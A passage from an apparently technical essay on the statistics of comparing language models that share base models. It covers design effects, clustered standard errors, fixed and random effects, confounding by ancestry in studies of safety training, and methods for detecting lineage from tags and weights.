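On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the roughly 3,000 questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models, but it's hard to see how separately trained models could match so closely. A researcher who relied on company names would have counted them as two independent cases.

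Shared errors can also affect how an outcome is measured, because researchers often use one model to grade another. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it would have given the same one. In several cases, judges overrated models from their own company by especially large amounts. If a study grades refusals with a model related to the treated ones, part of the measured effect could therefore come from the judge's errors.

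### Lineage or difficult questions?

These percentages measure whether two models fail on the *same questions*. They are not estimates of ρ, the intraclass correlation in the design effect, which measures whether two models have similar *overall scores*. Shared failures also don't establish common ancestry, because two unrelated models could both miss exactly the hardest fifth of a test.

If a question has one plausible wrong option and two silly ones, separately trained models will tend to pick the plausible one, as students do. A mistake in the answer key has a similar effect, since accurate models will all give the true answer and be marked wrong. That may be one reason agreement rises with accuracy. But models that learned from the same web pages may have picked up the same misconception there, which counts as shared lineage in the broad sense. Agreement rates alone can't separate these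 explanations.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found what looks like even stronger dependence. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, now superseded models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to forecast 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between pairs of models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. Some answers may have been in the training data, but removing the questions where that seemed likely barely changed the average. Using 0.77 in the design effect makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent models.

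That conclusion goes too far, because the same outcome enters every model's error. Consider two forecasters who know nothing and pick their probabilities independently at random, with a standard deviation of 0.25, on questions that come out yes half the time. The outcome has variance 0.25 and each set of guesses has variance 0.0625, so the correlation between their errors is

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8.

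Two unrelated forecasters would therefore look as dependent as Spiro's models. He says the errors of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that comparison is only useful if the human figures were calculated the same way on similar questions. A better test would correlate the models' probabilities separately for questions that came out yes and for those that came out no. But all three models leaned towards yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points, so they probably share some tendencies. Spiro suggests overlapping web text, similar post-training and similar architectures as causes, and says his study can't tell them apart.

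How much does correlation between unrelated families matter for the count? Let r be the correlation between two models from different families. The variance of the average becomes

(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ + (n − m)r].

With r = 0.3, the 24 models are equivalent to 2.6 independent models instead of 7, and adding more families could never raise that number above 1/0.3, or about 3.3. This makes an estimate of how often models in general help with dangerous requests much less precise.

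Correlation affects a comparison of treated with untreated models much less. Anything that shifts all 24 scores equally, such as an unusually hard set of questions, moves both averages by the same amount and cancels out of the difference. The researcher doesn't need to know r, because the standard error comes from the spread between models, which a common shift doesn't change.

Trouble returns when some families are closer than others. Suppose the six families are really three pairs, each trained on the outputs of one teacher, and that all eight models in a pair are as alike as members of a single family. Then m is 8, the design effect for whole-group adoption is 6.6, and the 24 models are worth fewer than 4. (Where the links branch in more complicated ways, the analysis needs a separate correlation for each pair of models.)

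### Standard errors that allow for families

In practice, researchers seldom estimate ρ and divide. They use *cluster-robust standard errors*, which take the dependence from the data. A model's residual is the distance between its score and the average of its group, treated or untreated. The ordinary formula squares each residual separately. The cluster-robust formula first combines the residuals within each family:

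uⱼ = (sum of family j's treated residuals)/N₁ − (sum of its untreated residuals)/N₀,

standard error = √(Σ uⱼ²).

If a whole family adopted the intervention and all its members scored above the treated average, their residuals add up and uⱼ is large. If the family has members in both groups, the residuals partly offset each other. The standard error can therefore grow or shrink, as in the table above, without anyone specifying ρ.

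The researcher has to decide what a cluster is. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that clustering matters for the design when the *assignment* of the treatment is correlated within clusters. It points out that the common reason for clustering, that outcomes are correlated, makes it hard to explain why one shouldn't cluster in a randomised experiment. If 12 of the 24 models had been chosen at random to receive the intervention, D would on average be a little below 1 and the design effect about 0.9, however similar the related models were. The ordinary standard error would then be roughly right.

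The rule is to cluster at the level at which someone decided whether to apply the treatment. If the maker of the base model applied the safety training and every descendant inherited it, the cluster is the base family. If each company made one decision for all its products, the cluster is the company, even if those products have different bases. But a researcher who treats the six bases as a sample of all the bases developers might use, and wants to draw conclusions about the rest, has to cluster by family regardless of how the treatment was assigned.

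A *mixed model* describes the dependence explicitly. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, used one to study whether larger models narrow the gap between questions asked in English and the same questions asked in their original language. Let π be the probability that a model answers an item correctly. Their equation is

log(π/(1 − π)) = β₀ + b₀f + u + v + (β₁ + b₁f) log P + β₂c + β₃c log P,

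where P is the model's number of parameters, c is 1 for the original language and 0 for English, and u and v are deviations for the language and the item. The family appears twice. The *family intercept* b₀f allows family f to be better or worse throughout, and the *family slope* b₁f allows size to matter more in one family than in another. Romanou and colleagues explain that without such terms the regression would treat correlated observations as independent and report intervals that are too narrow.

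For an intervention, the corresponding equation is

y = β₀ + b₀f + (β₁ + b₁f)T + e,

with T equal to 1 for treated models. Here β₁ is the average effect, and b₁f is the amount by which family f's effect differs from it. Leaving out the slope amounts to claiming that the intervention works equally well on every base. The slopes in Romanou and colleagues show how unsafe such a claim can be: the estimated benefit of size ran from 0.08 for the Apertus family to 0.57 for Gemma. They left one family out of the analysis because its four models are all the same size, so it offered no information about a slope. A family in which every model had the intervention has the same defect.

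It matters which variable's slope can vary by family. The *INCLUDE-2.0* equation lets the benefit of model size differ between families but uses the same β₂ for the language of the question in every family, so its interval for the language gap may still be too narrow.

### When there are only a few families

Cluster-robust standard errors are reliable when there are many clusters. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a guideline of about 50 from the econometricians Cameron and Miller. It also states that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test that should have a 5 percent false positive rate has a rate of 8 to 12 percent. Part of the problem is that the group averages are fitted to the same scores used to calculate the residuals, which pulls the residuals towards zero. Even without this, a sum of six squared numbers gives an imprecise estimate of a variance.

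Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) faced this difficulty with even fewer families in *Repetition, Not Length*. They found that models that read text aloud get the number of repetitions wrong when a sentence repeats a word many times. They tested six checkpoints on repetitive sentences and on control sentences of the same length, and the outcome was the difference between the percentages of each that were read exactly right. The six checkpoints belong to three families, with three sizes of Llasa, two sizes of Qwen3-TTS, and XTTS-v2.

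The estimated gap was about 76 points whichever way they analysed it. The 95 percent interval, a range that should contain the true value in 95 of 100 such studies, depended heavily on the method:

| Method | Number of clusters | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling families | 3 | 71.1 to 79.0 |
| Mixed model, normal approximation | 3 | 71.9 to 80.9 |
| Mixed model, allowing for three families | 3 | 66.6 to 86.3 |
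| Regression clustered by checkpoint | 6 | 63.2 to 89.2 |

Resampling three families gives the narrowest interval, even though treating the data as three cases instead of six should make a researcher less certain. This method, the *bootstrap*, draws three families at random with replacement, averages them and repeats this thousands of times. The average gaps in the three families were 78.9, 76.1 and 71.1. One draw in 27, or 3.7 percent, consists of the lowest family three times, and the same share consists of the highest family three times. A 95 percent interval cuts off only 2.5 percent at each end, so it is essentially the range from the lowest family average to the highest.

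Borodin and colleagues rejected the normal approximation as an artefact, since three families give little information about how much families vary. Their main text includes the widest interval in the table, but their conclusion gives the average gap over the six checkpoints, 76.7 points, with a narrower interval from 68.4 to 84.4. For a family they hadn't yet tested, they predicted a gap of 65.3 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 93.3. They then tested a fourth architecture, CosyVoice 2, and found a gap of 64.4. This supports the direction of the effect, but the closeness of the two numbers is partly luck, because the interval was wide enough to include almost any positive gap.

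The *wild cluster bootstrap* usually does better than the standard formula when there are few clusters. The researcher fits the regression with the effect forced to zero and keeps the residuals. For each family, the researcher randomly keeps or flips the signs of all its residuals together, with equal probability. Adding these residuals to the fitted values gives an artificial data set in which the intervention has no effect but related models still resemble each other. The researcher creates many such data sets and, in each, divides the estimated effect by its cluster-robust standard error. The p-value is the share of these data sets in which this ratio is at least as extreme as in the real data.

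Six families allow 2⁶ = 64 patterns of signs. Reversing every sign gives an equally extreme ratio, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. With three families it is 0.25, so no result could be significant. The method can also be very unreliable if only one or two families had the intervention.

A *randomisation test* is simpler still. Suppose three of six families adopted the intervention, and that they have the three lowest average rates of harmful compliance. If the intervention did nothing and chance had picked the adopters, each choice of three families would have been equally likely. There are 20 such choices:

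6! / (3! × 3!) = 20.

Only one of the 20 ways to choose three adopters from six families picks the three lowest families, so the one-sided p-value is 1/20 = 0.05. This is the smallest p-value possible with this design, even if every adopting model refused everything and each family had a thousand members. The smallest two-sided p-value is 0.10. With four adopters among eight families, there are 70 possible choices, and the smallest one-sided p-value falls to 1/70, or about 0.014.

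There are many more possible assignments when adoption varies within families. If two of the four models in each of six families have the intervention, there are six ways to choose the two models in each family, and 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations across all six. The same 24 models can then provide strong evidence about the effect on these six bases. However, the test requires every combination to have been equally likely, and developers don't decide on safety training at random.

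### False associations and bias

Family resemblance does the most harm when models in the same family are alike in both the intervention and the outcome. *Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference* (Lee and Ogburn, 2019) showed that dependence among connected subjects can produce associations between unrelated variables. Suppose an intervention has no effect, and three of six families adopt it by chance. The standard error of the difference between the averages is then √3.4, or about 1.8, times what the formula for independent models gives. A test that ignores ancestry would find a significant effect roughly 30 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. If adoption were unrelated to family, the same resemblance in the scores would do almost no harm.

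In that example, the false associations favour the intervention as often as they count against it, and they would shrink as more families joined the study. A standard error that accounts for shared ancestry is enough to guard against them. But if adoption depends on a feature of the base model that also affects the scores, the estimate is biased in one direction however many families there are, and the standard error does not correct for this.

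None of these corrections removes bias. Among the twelve invented models, the treated ones comply with 9.3 fewer percentage points of harmful requests on average, with an ordinary standard error of 4.5. Clustering by base, in the basic form given above, reduces the standard error to 2.6, which makes the result look more convincing. But within bases A, B and C, the differences are only 2, 4 and 3 points. As in the first invented example, most of the gap comes from the bases, since half of the treated models were built on A. A mixed model would move the estimate towards the within-base differences, but it assumes that a family's intercept is unrelated to whether its members adopted the training, and here the two are clearly related.

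## When ancestry decides who adopts the intervention: confounding by base model

In the twelve-model table, three of the four developers who built on base A used safety training, but only one of the four who built on B did. Models built on A comply with few harmful requests with or without the training, and models built on B comply with many. The models with safety training would therefore comply with fewer harmful requests on average even if the training had no effect.

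A *causal graph* makes this structure explicit. It has one point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. Here there are three arrows:

- base model → adoption of safety training
- base model → harmful compliance
- adoption of safety training → harmful compliance

The third arrow is the effect the researcher wants to estimate. The other two form a *back-door path*, which runs from adoption back to the base model and then forward to harmful compliance. This path would make adoption and compliance correlate even if the training did nothing. The researcher can block it by comparing only models that share a base.

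A base model can influence adoption in several ways. Its maker may publish a ready-made safety recipe, which makes adoption easier for everyone who builds on that base. Its licence may require safeguards. A base that runs on a home computer will attract hobbyists, who probably skip safety training more often than companies do. An unsafe base can also increase adoption, if it is so notorious for answering anything that its users feel obliged to add safety training. In that case the treated models would come mostly from the worst base, and training that works could look useless or even harmful. So a researcher can't assume that confounding by base always makes the intervention look better than it is.

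Holding the base fixed also holds fixed everything that went into it, such as its size, its pretraining data and any filtering its maker never disclosed, so the researcher doesn't need to know which of these matters. Safety training may have changed a finished model's benchmark score, which makes that score a problem to adjust for, but it can't have changed the base because the developer picked it before the training began.

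In the twelve-model table, the share of developers who adopted is 0.75 on A, 0.5 on C and 0.25 on B, and the families' average rates are 8.5, 19.5 and 29 percent. The line that best fits these three points falls by 41 points as adoption goes from none to all. The pooled estimate is a mixture of this slope and the within-base estimate,

(2.5 × −3.0 + 0.5 × −41) / 3 = −9.3,

where 2.5 and 0.5 measure how much adoption varies within and between bases. The random-effects estimate replaces 0.5 with 0.5ψ, where, for families of four,

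### Comparing models on the same base

The simplest method takes the difference between treated and untreated models within each base and then averages the differences.

| Base model | Treated average (%) | Untreated average (%) | Difference (points) | Treated models, n₁ | Untreated models, n₀ | Weight, n₁n₀/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 | −2 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| B | 26 | 30 | −4 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
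| C | 18 | 21 | −3 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

Here n is the number of models in the family. The weighted average is

(0.75 × −2 + 0.75 × −4 + 1.00 × −3) / 2.5 = −3.0 points.

A regression with *fixed effects* gives the same answer. Its equation is

y = α_b + βT + e,

where α_b is a separate intercept for each base, T is 1 for treated models and 0 for the rest, and β is the effect. The weights reflect precision. A difference between averages of n₁ and n₀ models has variance σ_E²(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), which equals σ_E² divided by n₁n₀/n, so a family with an even split counts for more than a lopsided one of the same size.

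Fitting three intercepts and one effect to twelve scores leaves eight degrees of freedom, and the typical residual is 1.09 points. The effect's standard error is 1.09/√2.5 = 0.69, and its 95 percent interval runs from −4.6 to −1.4. The pooled comparison, which ignores the bases, gives −9.3 with a standard error of 4.5 and an interval from −19.4 to 0.7. The within-base estimate is a third as large, but it is much stronger evidence of an effect.

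If the six treated models had kept their bases but scored like the untreated models on those bases, they would have averaged 17.0 percent, compared with 23.7 percent for the untreated group. The treated models would therefore have scored 6.7 points lower even without safety training. The training accounts for the remaining 2.7 points of the difference, which is its average effect on the six models that had it. Clustering by base reduces the standard error from 4.5 to 2.6 but doesn't change the estimate of −9.3.

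A randomisation test can respect the bases too. Instead of reassigning the label "treated" among all twelve models, the researcher reassigns it only among models with the same base. There are 4 ways to choose three treated models on A, 4 ways to choose one on B and 6 ways to choose two on C, so there are

4 × 4 × 6 = 96

possible assignments. The real one gives the most negative estimate of all, because the treated models have the lowest scores on every base. The p-value is therefore 1/96, or about 0.01. The most positive estimate among the 96 is only +2.6, so the two-sided p-value is the same. The test allows adoption to be more common on one base than on another. It does assume that, on any one base, every choice of adopters was equally likely.

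In this table, −3.0 also happens to be the plain average over bases and over models. Suppose instead that one base has 40 models, 39 of them treated, and an effect of −8. A second base has two treated and two untreated models and an effect of −2. The weights are 0.975 and 1, so the fixed-effect estimate is −5.0, whereas the average effect over all 44 models is −7.5. A researcher who wants the average over models, bases or users should estimate each base's difference separately and then weight the differences by number of models, equally, or by number of users.

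### Families in which everyone or no one adopts

If every developer on a base adopts the intervention, or none does, the base's weight in the fixed-effect estimate, n₁n₀/n, is zero. Adding a base D with five treated models, all at 4 percent, to the table would leave the estimate at −3.0. A base with only one model also has zero weight. The estimate therefore describes only the bases on which some developers used safety training and others did not, and these may be unusual.

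Fixed effects also can't evaluate anything that a whole family has in common. If the maker of a base removed dangerous chemistry from the pretraining text, or applied safety training before releasing the weights, every descendant inherits the result, and the intercept α_b absorbs it along with everything else about the base.

A *random-effects* model keeps these families. It treats the bases' deviations as draws from one distribution, which lets the researcher also use comparisons between families. In the twelve-model table, the share of developers who adopted is 0.75 on A, 0.5 on C and 0.25 on B, and the families' average rates are 8.5, 19.5 and 29 percent. The line that best fits these three points falls by 41 points as adoption goes from none to all. The pooled estimate is a mixture of this slope and the within-base estimate,

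(2.5 × −3.0 + 0.5 × −41) / 3 = −9.3,

where 2.5 and 0.5 measure how much adoption varies within and between bases. The random-effects estimate replaces 0.5 with 0.5ψ (and the 3 with 2.5 + 0.5ψ), where, for families of four,

ψ = σ_E² / (σ_E² + 4σ_F²).

As the differences between families grow, ψ falls from near 1 to near 0, and the result moves from near the pooled estimate to near the fixed-effect estimate.

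The estimated effect then depends on how the software estimates the family variance σ_F². Maximum likelihood gives a very large σ_F² for these data and an effect of −3.0. A formula common in econometrics estimates σ_F² from the residuals of the line fitted through the family averages. That line passes almost exactly through all three averages, so the residuals are very small, ψ is about 0.8, and the estimated effect is −8.2. Both are standard ways to fit the same model to the same twelve numbers. But the model assumes that a base's deviation is unrelated to how many of its users adopt, which is plainly false here.

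The economist Yair Mundlak proposed a remedy in 1978, which is to add each family's average of T to the random-effects equation:

y = β₀ + βT + γT̄ + b₀f + e.

T̄ is the share of models in family f that had the intervention, and b₀f is the family's remaining deviation. The estimate of β is then the fixed-effect estimate, −3.0, however large σ_F² is. The estimate of γ is −41 − (−3), or −38. A γ far from zero is a warning that the ordinary random-effects estimate mixes the effect of the intervention with that of the models' ancestry.

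Unlike fixed effects, Mundlak's version can include characteristics of the base itself, such as its size. Families without variation help to estimate those coefficients but not β. With only three families, γ is useful only as a warning sign. If we extend the line to a base on which everyone adopts, it predicts an impossible harmful compliance rate of −1.5 percent.

### When relatives differ in more than the intervention

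All of this assumes that, without safety training, the developers who used it would have had about the same results as those on the same base who didn't. But developers who use safety training may also be more careful about everything else. Suppose that 80 percent of adopters and 30 percent of non-adopters on each base are careful, and that a careful developer's other habits reduce harmful compliance by 4 points. Carefulness then contributes (0.8 − 0.3) × −4 = −2 points to the comparison, and safety training accounts for only 1 point of the 3-point reduction.

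Epidemiologists have the same problem when they compare siblings to remove the influence of family background. Frisell and colleagues (2012), in *Sibling Comparison Designs*, showed that when siblings are less alike in a confounder than in the exposure, the confounder biases a comparison within families more than it biases an ordinary comparison.

To see why, let U be developer skill, and suppose that skill is one of the causes of adoption. The bias from skill is proportional to the variance of U divided by the variance of T. If ρ_U and ρ_T are the intraclass correlations of skill and adoption within base families, a comparison inside families keeps a share 1 − ρ_U of the first variance and 1 − ρ_T of the second. It therefore multiplies the bias from skill by

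(1 − ρ_U) / (1 − ρ_T).

If skill is unrelated to the base and adoption has an intraclass correlation of 0.6, the factor is 1/0.4 = 2.5. When a base comes with a safety recipe, most developers who use that base adopt the recipe because it's there, so we learn little about them from their adoption. The few who don't adopt it are likely to be unusual, and a comparison within the family depends heavily on them.

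Random errors in recording adoption also shrink a within-family estimate more than an ordinary one. If λ is the share of the recorded variation in adoption that is real, the errors multiply an ordinary estimate by λ and a within-family estimate by (λ − ρ_T)/(1 − ρ_T). With λ = 0.9 and ρ_T = 0.6, these factors are 0.9 and 0.75, so an effect of −4 would appear as −3.6 in the ordinary estimate and −3.0 in the within-family one. These figures are approximate for a yes-or-no treatment. Errors in recording which base a developer used let some confounding by base back in.

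How serious the objection is depends on how much bias the bases cause. In the twelve-model table, five-sixths (2.5/3) of the variation in adoption is within bases, so the within-base comparison multiplies the bias from skill by at most 1.2, but it removes 6.7 points of bias from ancestry. The pooled estimate could be better only if skill biased it by more than 33 points in the same direction, which is absurd when the untreated models average 23.7 percent. The objection could well be decisive in a data set where nearly everyone on a base makes the same choice and the bases behave much alike.

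A researcher can also look for signs of developer skill. If the same developers have earlier models, the researcher can add those models' scores to the regression. The researcher can also compare developers on an outcome that safety training shouldn't affect, such as how often a model writes code that fails to run. If adopters do better on this than other developers using the same base, they are probably more skilled in general, and their models' lower harmful compliance is weaker evidence that the training works. If they don't, confounding by skill is somewhat less likely, though a developer can be careful about safety without producing a model that writes better code.

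### A leaderboard sorted by base model

In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) used data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face ran until March 2025, to study whether improving one ability in a model improves another. Models that follow instructions well also tend to be good at mathematics, but this could be because a strong base model helps with both. The researchers therefore treated the base model as a common confounder and analysed each base's descendants separately.

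Jin and colleagues first had to identify each model's original base. The leaderboard lists 4,576 models with scores on six benchmarks, but its base-model column usually names a model that has already been fine-tuned. They wrote a program that looks for the base in a model's name and then, if necessary, in its architecture and parameter count. The program leaves the base blank when the evidence is weak. It identified a base for 3,360 models. Two descendants of Meta's Llama-3-8B can still share a later, fine-tuned parent, so grouping models by original base doesn't make the models within a group independent.

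One of their tests shows how much the base model matters for predicting scores. They took the descendants of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, hid about half the scores on three benchmarks and predicted them from the remaining scores. For 19 of the 20 possible choices of three benchmarks, predictions were more accurate when they used only this family than when they used the whole leaderboard. In one case, the typical error fell from 12.4 points to 7.0.

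Their main analysis covers over 1,500 models and rests on two hypotheses. The first is that a few hidden abilities determine the six benchmark scores in the same way for every base, so that x = Gz, where x is the list of scores, z the list of abilities and G a fixed table of weights. The second is that the abilities form a hierarchy,

zᵢ = Σ_{j<i} w_{ji} z_j + (ability i's own source of variation).

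The weights w may differ between bases, but the order of the abilities must be the same in all of them. The algorithm first uses independent component analysis to find statistically independent sources of variation within each base. It then tries every way of matching up these sources and keeps the one in which a single set of hidden abilities best fits all the bases.

With three abilities, the best-fitting model runs from general reasoning to instruction following to advanced mathematics. The link from instruction following to mathematics has a weight of 0.27 and 0.31 for two Llama bases, and 0.59 and 0.54 for two Qwen bases. Jin and colleagues got this fit after dropping a fifth base, Qwen2-7B, because it didn't match the pattern, and they limit their causal conclusions to the other four. In a blog post of the same title, they report that adding two smaller bases turned the first factor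 into a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following, while the link from instruction following to mathematics held up better.

Analysing each base separately removes confounding by base, but the sibling objection applies to the confounding that remains. If skilled developers improve both instruction following and mathematics, the two will rise together among the descendants of one base even if neither affects the other. The method allows for a little such dependence, but a lot could be mistaken for a causal link.

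Jin and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which they fine-tuned four base models on GPT-4's answers to the prompts of IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark. Each row below compares a checkpoint with its own fine-tuned copy, so neither the base model nor the developer's skill can confound the result.

| Base model | Instruction following, before and after (%) | Advanced mathematics, before and after (%) |
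|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12, 50 | 5, 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33, 50 | 23, 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36, 55 | 29, 32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16, 63 | 13, 12 |

The gains in instruction following are unsurprising because the training used the benchmark's own prompts. Mathematics scores rose by 5 and 3 points on the Qwen bases but did not rise on the other two. These figures support the link only for Qwen, although the paper presents the experiment as support for the link in general, and differences of a few points could be due to chance.

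They also used the leaderboard to estimate the average effect of fine-tuning, by comparing fine-tuned with merely pretrained models at each level of pretraining compute and averaging over the levels. Fine-tuning appeared to raise scores by 13.9 points on instruction following and 3.7 on mathematics, and to lower them by 4.4 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. This method adjusts for only one characteristic of the base model. Two base models with the same compute may still differ in their data, and so in how much they gain from fine-tuning.

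Jin and colleagues warn that the estimates are causal only if developers apply a similar mix of fine-tuning to every base model. They consider this assumption hard to defend. It would fail if developers who wanted a good mathematics model chose Qwen because it gains more in mathematics. Comparing models that share a base would give fairer estimates, one for Qwen and one for Llama. But an average of the two could still give the most weight to the base that developers chose because fine-tuning works well on it.

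### Does a developer effect measure skill?

A researcher who doesn't know the base models might adjust for the developer instead. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this to find out whether leading companies have private techniques that give them better models for the same computing power. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and estimated

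ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c log c + δ_t + ν_j + ε.

Here y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing, and c is its training compute, calculated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. δ_t is an intercept for each of three release periods, and ν_j is an intercept for the developer. Ten major developers have their own intercepts, and the rest share three, one each for small, medium and large models. The error term ε includes whatever is specific to the model.

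The equation accounts for 52.6 percent of the variance in the full sample. To divide this among the variables, Mertens and colleagues averaged each variable's contribution over every order in which the variables could enter the regression. Compute accounts for 32 percent of the variance and the developer for 13.7 percent. The researchers also express developer effects as multiples of compute, 10^(ν/β_c). By this measure, small developers would need about 60 times Microsoft's compute to match its performance, but only 2.3 times DeepSeek's. Efficiency also varies among models from the same developer. Among the ten major developers, after subtracting each developer's average, a model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

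One reason to doubt that ν_j measures skill is that 770 of the leaderboard entries go back to only 211 base models, so at least 559 entries reuse a base that another entry also uses. For models built on someone else's base, Mertens and colleagues generally used the amount of text that went into the base. A company that lightly fine-tunes an excellent base will then seem very good at turning compute into performance, although the base's maker did most of the work. This probably matters most for the small developers, because every other developer is compared with them. If the small developers had chosen different bases, Microsoft's multiple would have changed even if Microsoft had done nothing differently.

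Second, Mertens and colleagues count "teacher models" as part of the secret sauce, along with fine-tuning strategies, good data and engineering. This fits their definition, which covers any systematic difference in efficiency between developers. But c includes only the student's own training, so when a small model learns from a large one, the compute that went into the teacher makes the student's developer look more efficient. Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained on synthetic data (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*), may be an example. It is unclear how much of the 60-fold advantage comes from this.

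The developer effect therefore fairly describes what we can predict about a model from its developer's name, given the model's compute and date. But it is weak evidence about the developer's know-how, because some of the advantage could disappear if the developer lost access to a teacher model or switched to another base model.

Clustering the standard errors by developer, as Mertens and colleagues did, doesn't solve this. Two companies that fine-tune the same base model fall into different clusters, so the formula treats them as independent. The major developers also have their own intercepts, which makes each one's residuals add up to zero. Because the clustered formula begins by adding up each cluster's residuals, a company's good or bad luck contributes almost nothing to the standard error of its own effect. That may explain why Nvidia's effect of 1.41 has a standard error of only 0.07.

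Including intercepts for both the base and the developer can separate their effects if several developers use the same bases and some developers use several bases, as Cursor has done with Kimi and Qwen. If a company builds only on its own bases and nobody else uses them, no regression can separate its skill in post-training from the quality of its pretraining. In a study of safety training, adjusting for the developer alone is not enough, because one company's treated and untreated models may have different bases. The difference between the bases would then be counted as an effect of the training.

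### Choices made during pretraining

Comparing models that share a base doesn't help determine how to make the base. Liu and colleagues studied 92 models pretrained from scratch and excluded fine-tuned and merged models, so none should have inherited another's weights. They recorded each model's size, architecture and mix of training data, and used decision trees to predict its scores on 12 benchmarks. Adding design choices to a prediction based on model size and amount of training text reduced the error by 3 to 28 percent, depending on the benchmark.

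Liu and colleagues found that models with more than about 20 to 25 percent code in their training data did better at programming but worse on several language tasks. A share of 15 to 25 percent seemed to balance the two. Models that produce a lot of web-like text did worse on a test of truthfulness. Liu and colleagues mostly describe these findings as associations and say that causal claims would require experiments. They are less cautious in one heading, where they write of code that "too much is harmful" to language tasks.

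Shared ancestry here takes the form of shared data. At least eleven of the 92 models are from the Pythia series by EleutherAI, a research group. They differ mainly in size and in whether EleutherAI removed duplicate documents from the training text, so they provide eleven useful cases for a question about model size but closer to one for a question about the share of code. Giving Pythia its own intercept would remove it from that second comparison altogether.

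Liu and colleagues tested the main findings by training models of 460 million parameters on different mixtures of data. The results mostly agreed with the predictions, except that a model with 50 percent web text did slightly better than one with 30 percent on one measure of truthfulness. These models are small, and each run stopped after a tenth of its planned training. But the researchers chose the mixtures themselves, so a developer's other habits can't explain the differences.

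## Measuring how closely two models are related

To correct for redundancy or confounding by base model, a researcher has to know which models are related. The invented tables listed each model's base. For real models, the evidence comes from published records, the weights, or the text the models produce, and all three can miss real links or suggest false ones.

### What developers declare

On Hugging Face, anyone who uploads a fine-tuned model can add a tag naming the model it started from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used the tags and documentation of all 1.86 million models then on the site to group the models into family trees. The tree of IBM's Granite 3.1, for instance, has 147 models in up to five generations. Of the base model's 18 children, 13 are compressed copies of it, which would add almost nothing to a study of safety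 training. Only two of the 18 have children of their own.

The trees can be incomplete or wrong because they rely on tags. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that declaring a parent is optional and that the site doesn't verify it. Model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, could fill some gaps. But Laufer and colleagues found a card for only 67 percent of models, with a median length of 238 words. A child's card is about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 percent of derived models have cards with phrases such as "automatically generated". The documentation is therefore thinnest for the descendants, whose training a study most needs to know about. The declared links also cover only weights, so they don't reveal distillation.

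Laufer and colleagues measured how much related models resemble each other by comparing their metadata, which includes tags for licence, language and task. They used three measures. Levenshtein distance counts the character changes needed to turn one text into another. The bag-of-words measure compares how often each term appears, and TF-IDF does the same but gives rare terms more weight. By all three measures, models from the same family are more alike than random pairs, and the resemblance decreases with distance in the family tree.

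Siblings were more alike than parent and child. If the changes were random, the opposite would be true, because a child would differ from its parent by one set of changes and from its sibling by two. Laufer and colleagues infer that the changes mostly go in the same direction. For example, children tend to drop languages other than English and switch to more permissive licences. The averages mainly reflect families with popular parents, because a parent with 500 children has 124,750 pairs of children.

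None of this shows that siblings behave more alike than parent and child, because two developers who use the same fine-tuning software may end up with nearly identical tags on models that answer quite differently. But siblings could well behave more alike too, since most developers who start from a base model want a helpful assistant. If so, counting steps in the tree would be a poor measure of relatedness, because it puts siblings two steps apart and parent and child only one.

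### Testing for a common origin in the weights

When the weights are public, a researcher can check a declared link or find an undeclared one. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test the null hypothesis

H₀: θ₁ and θ₂ are independent,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the complete weights of two models. They treat only the starting weights as random. Two models that began pretraining from separately drawn random weights therefore count as independent, even if they learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs.

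The test relies on a symmetry of neural networks. Each layer contains thousands of *hidden units*, and swapping two units along with their connections leaves the network's output unchanged. Their order is an accident of the random starting weights, and ordinary training doesn't rearrange it. A fine-tuned copy keeps its parent's order, whereas a separately trained model has an unrelated one. The test has three steps:

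1. Calculate how similar the weights of the two models are, position by position.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of the first model at random and calculate the similarity again. Repeat this T times.
3. Set p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as similar as the original) / (T + 1).

If the models are independent, the original order is one more random order, equally likely to rank anywhere among the shuffles, so the p-value is exact whatever data the developers used. With 99 shuffles the p-value can't go below 0.01, so Zhu and colleagues also devised a faster version. It pairs each unit in one model with its closest match in the other, checks whether the pairing follows the original order, and combines the p-values from all layers.

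The tests covered 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama-7B, which make 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values. One of the related models, Llemma, was built by further training CodeLlama, which Meta had built by further training Llama 2. These two stages added 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third of the amount used in Llama 2's original pretraining. The tests also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2.

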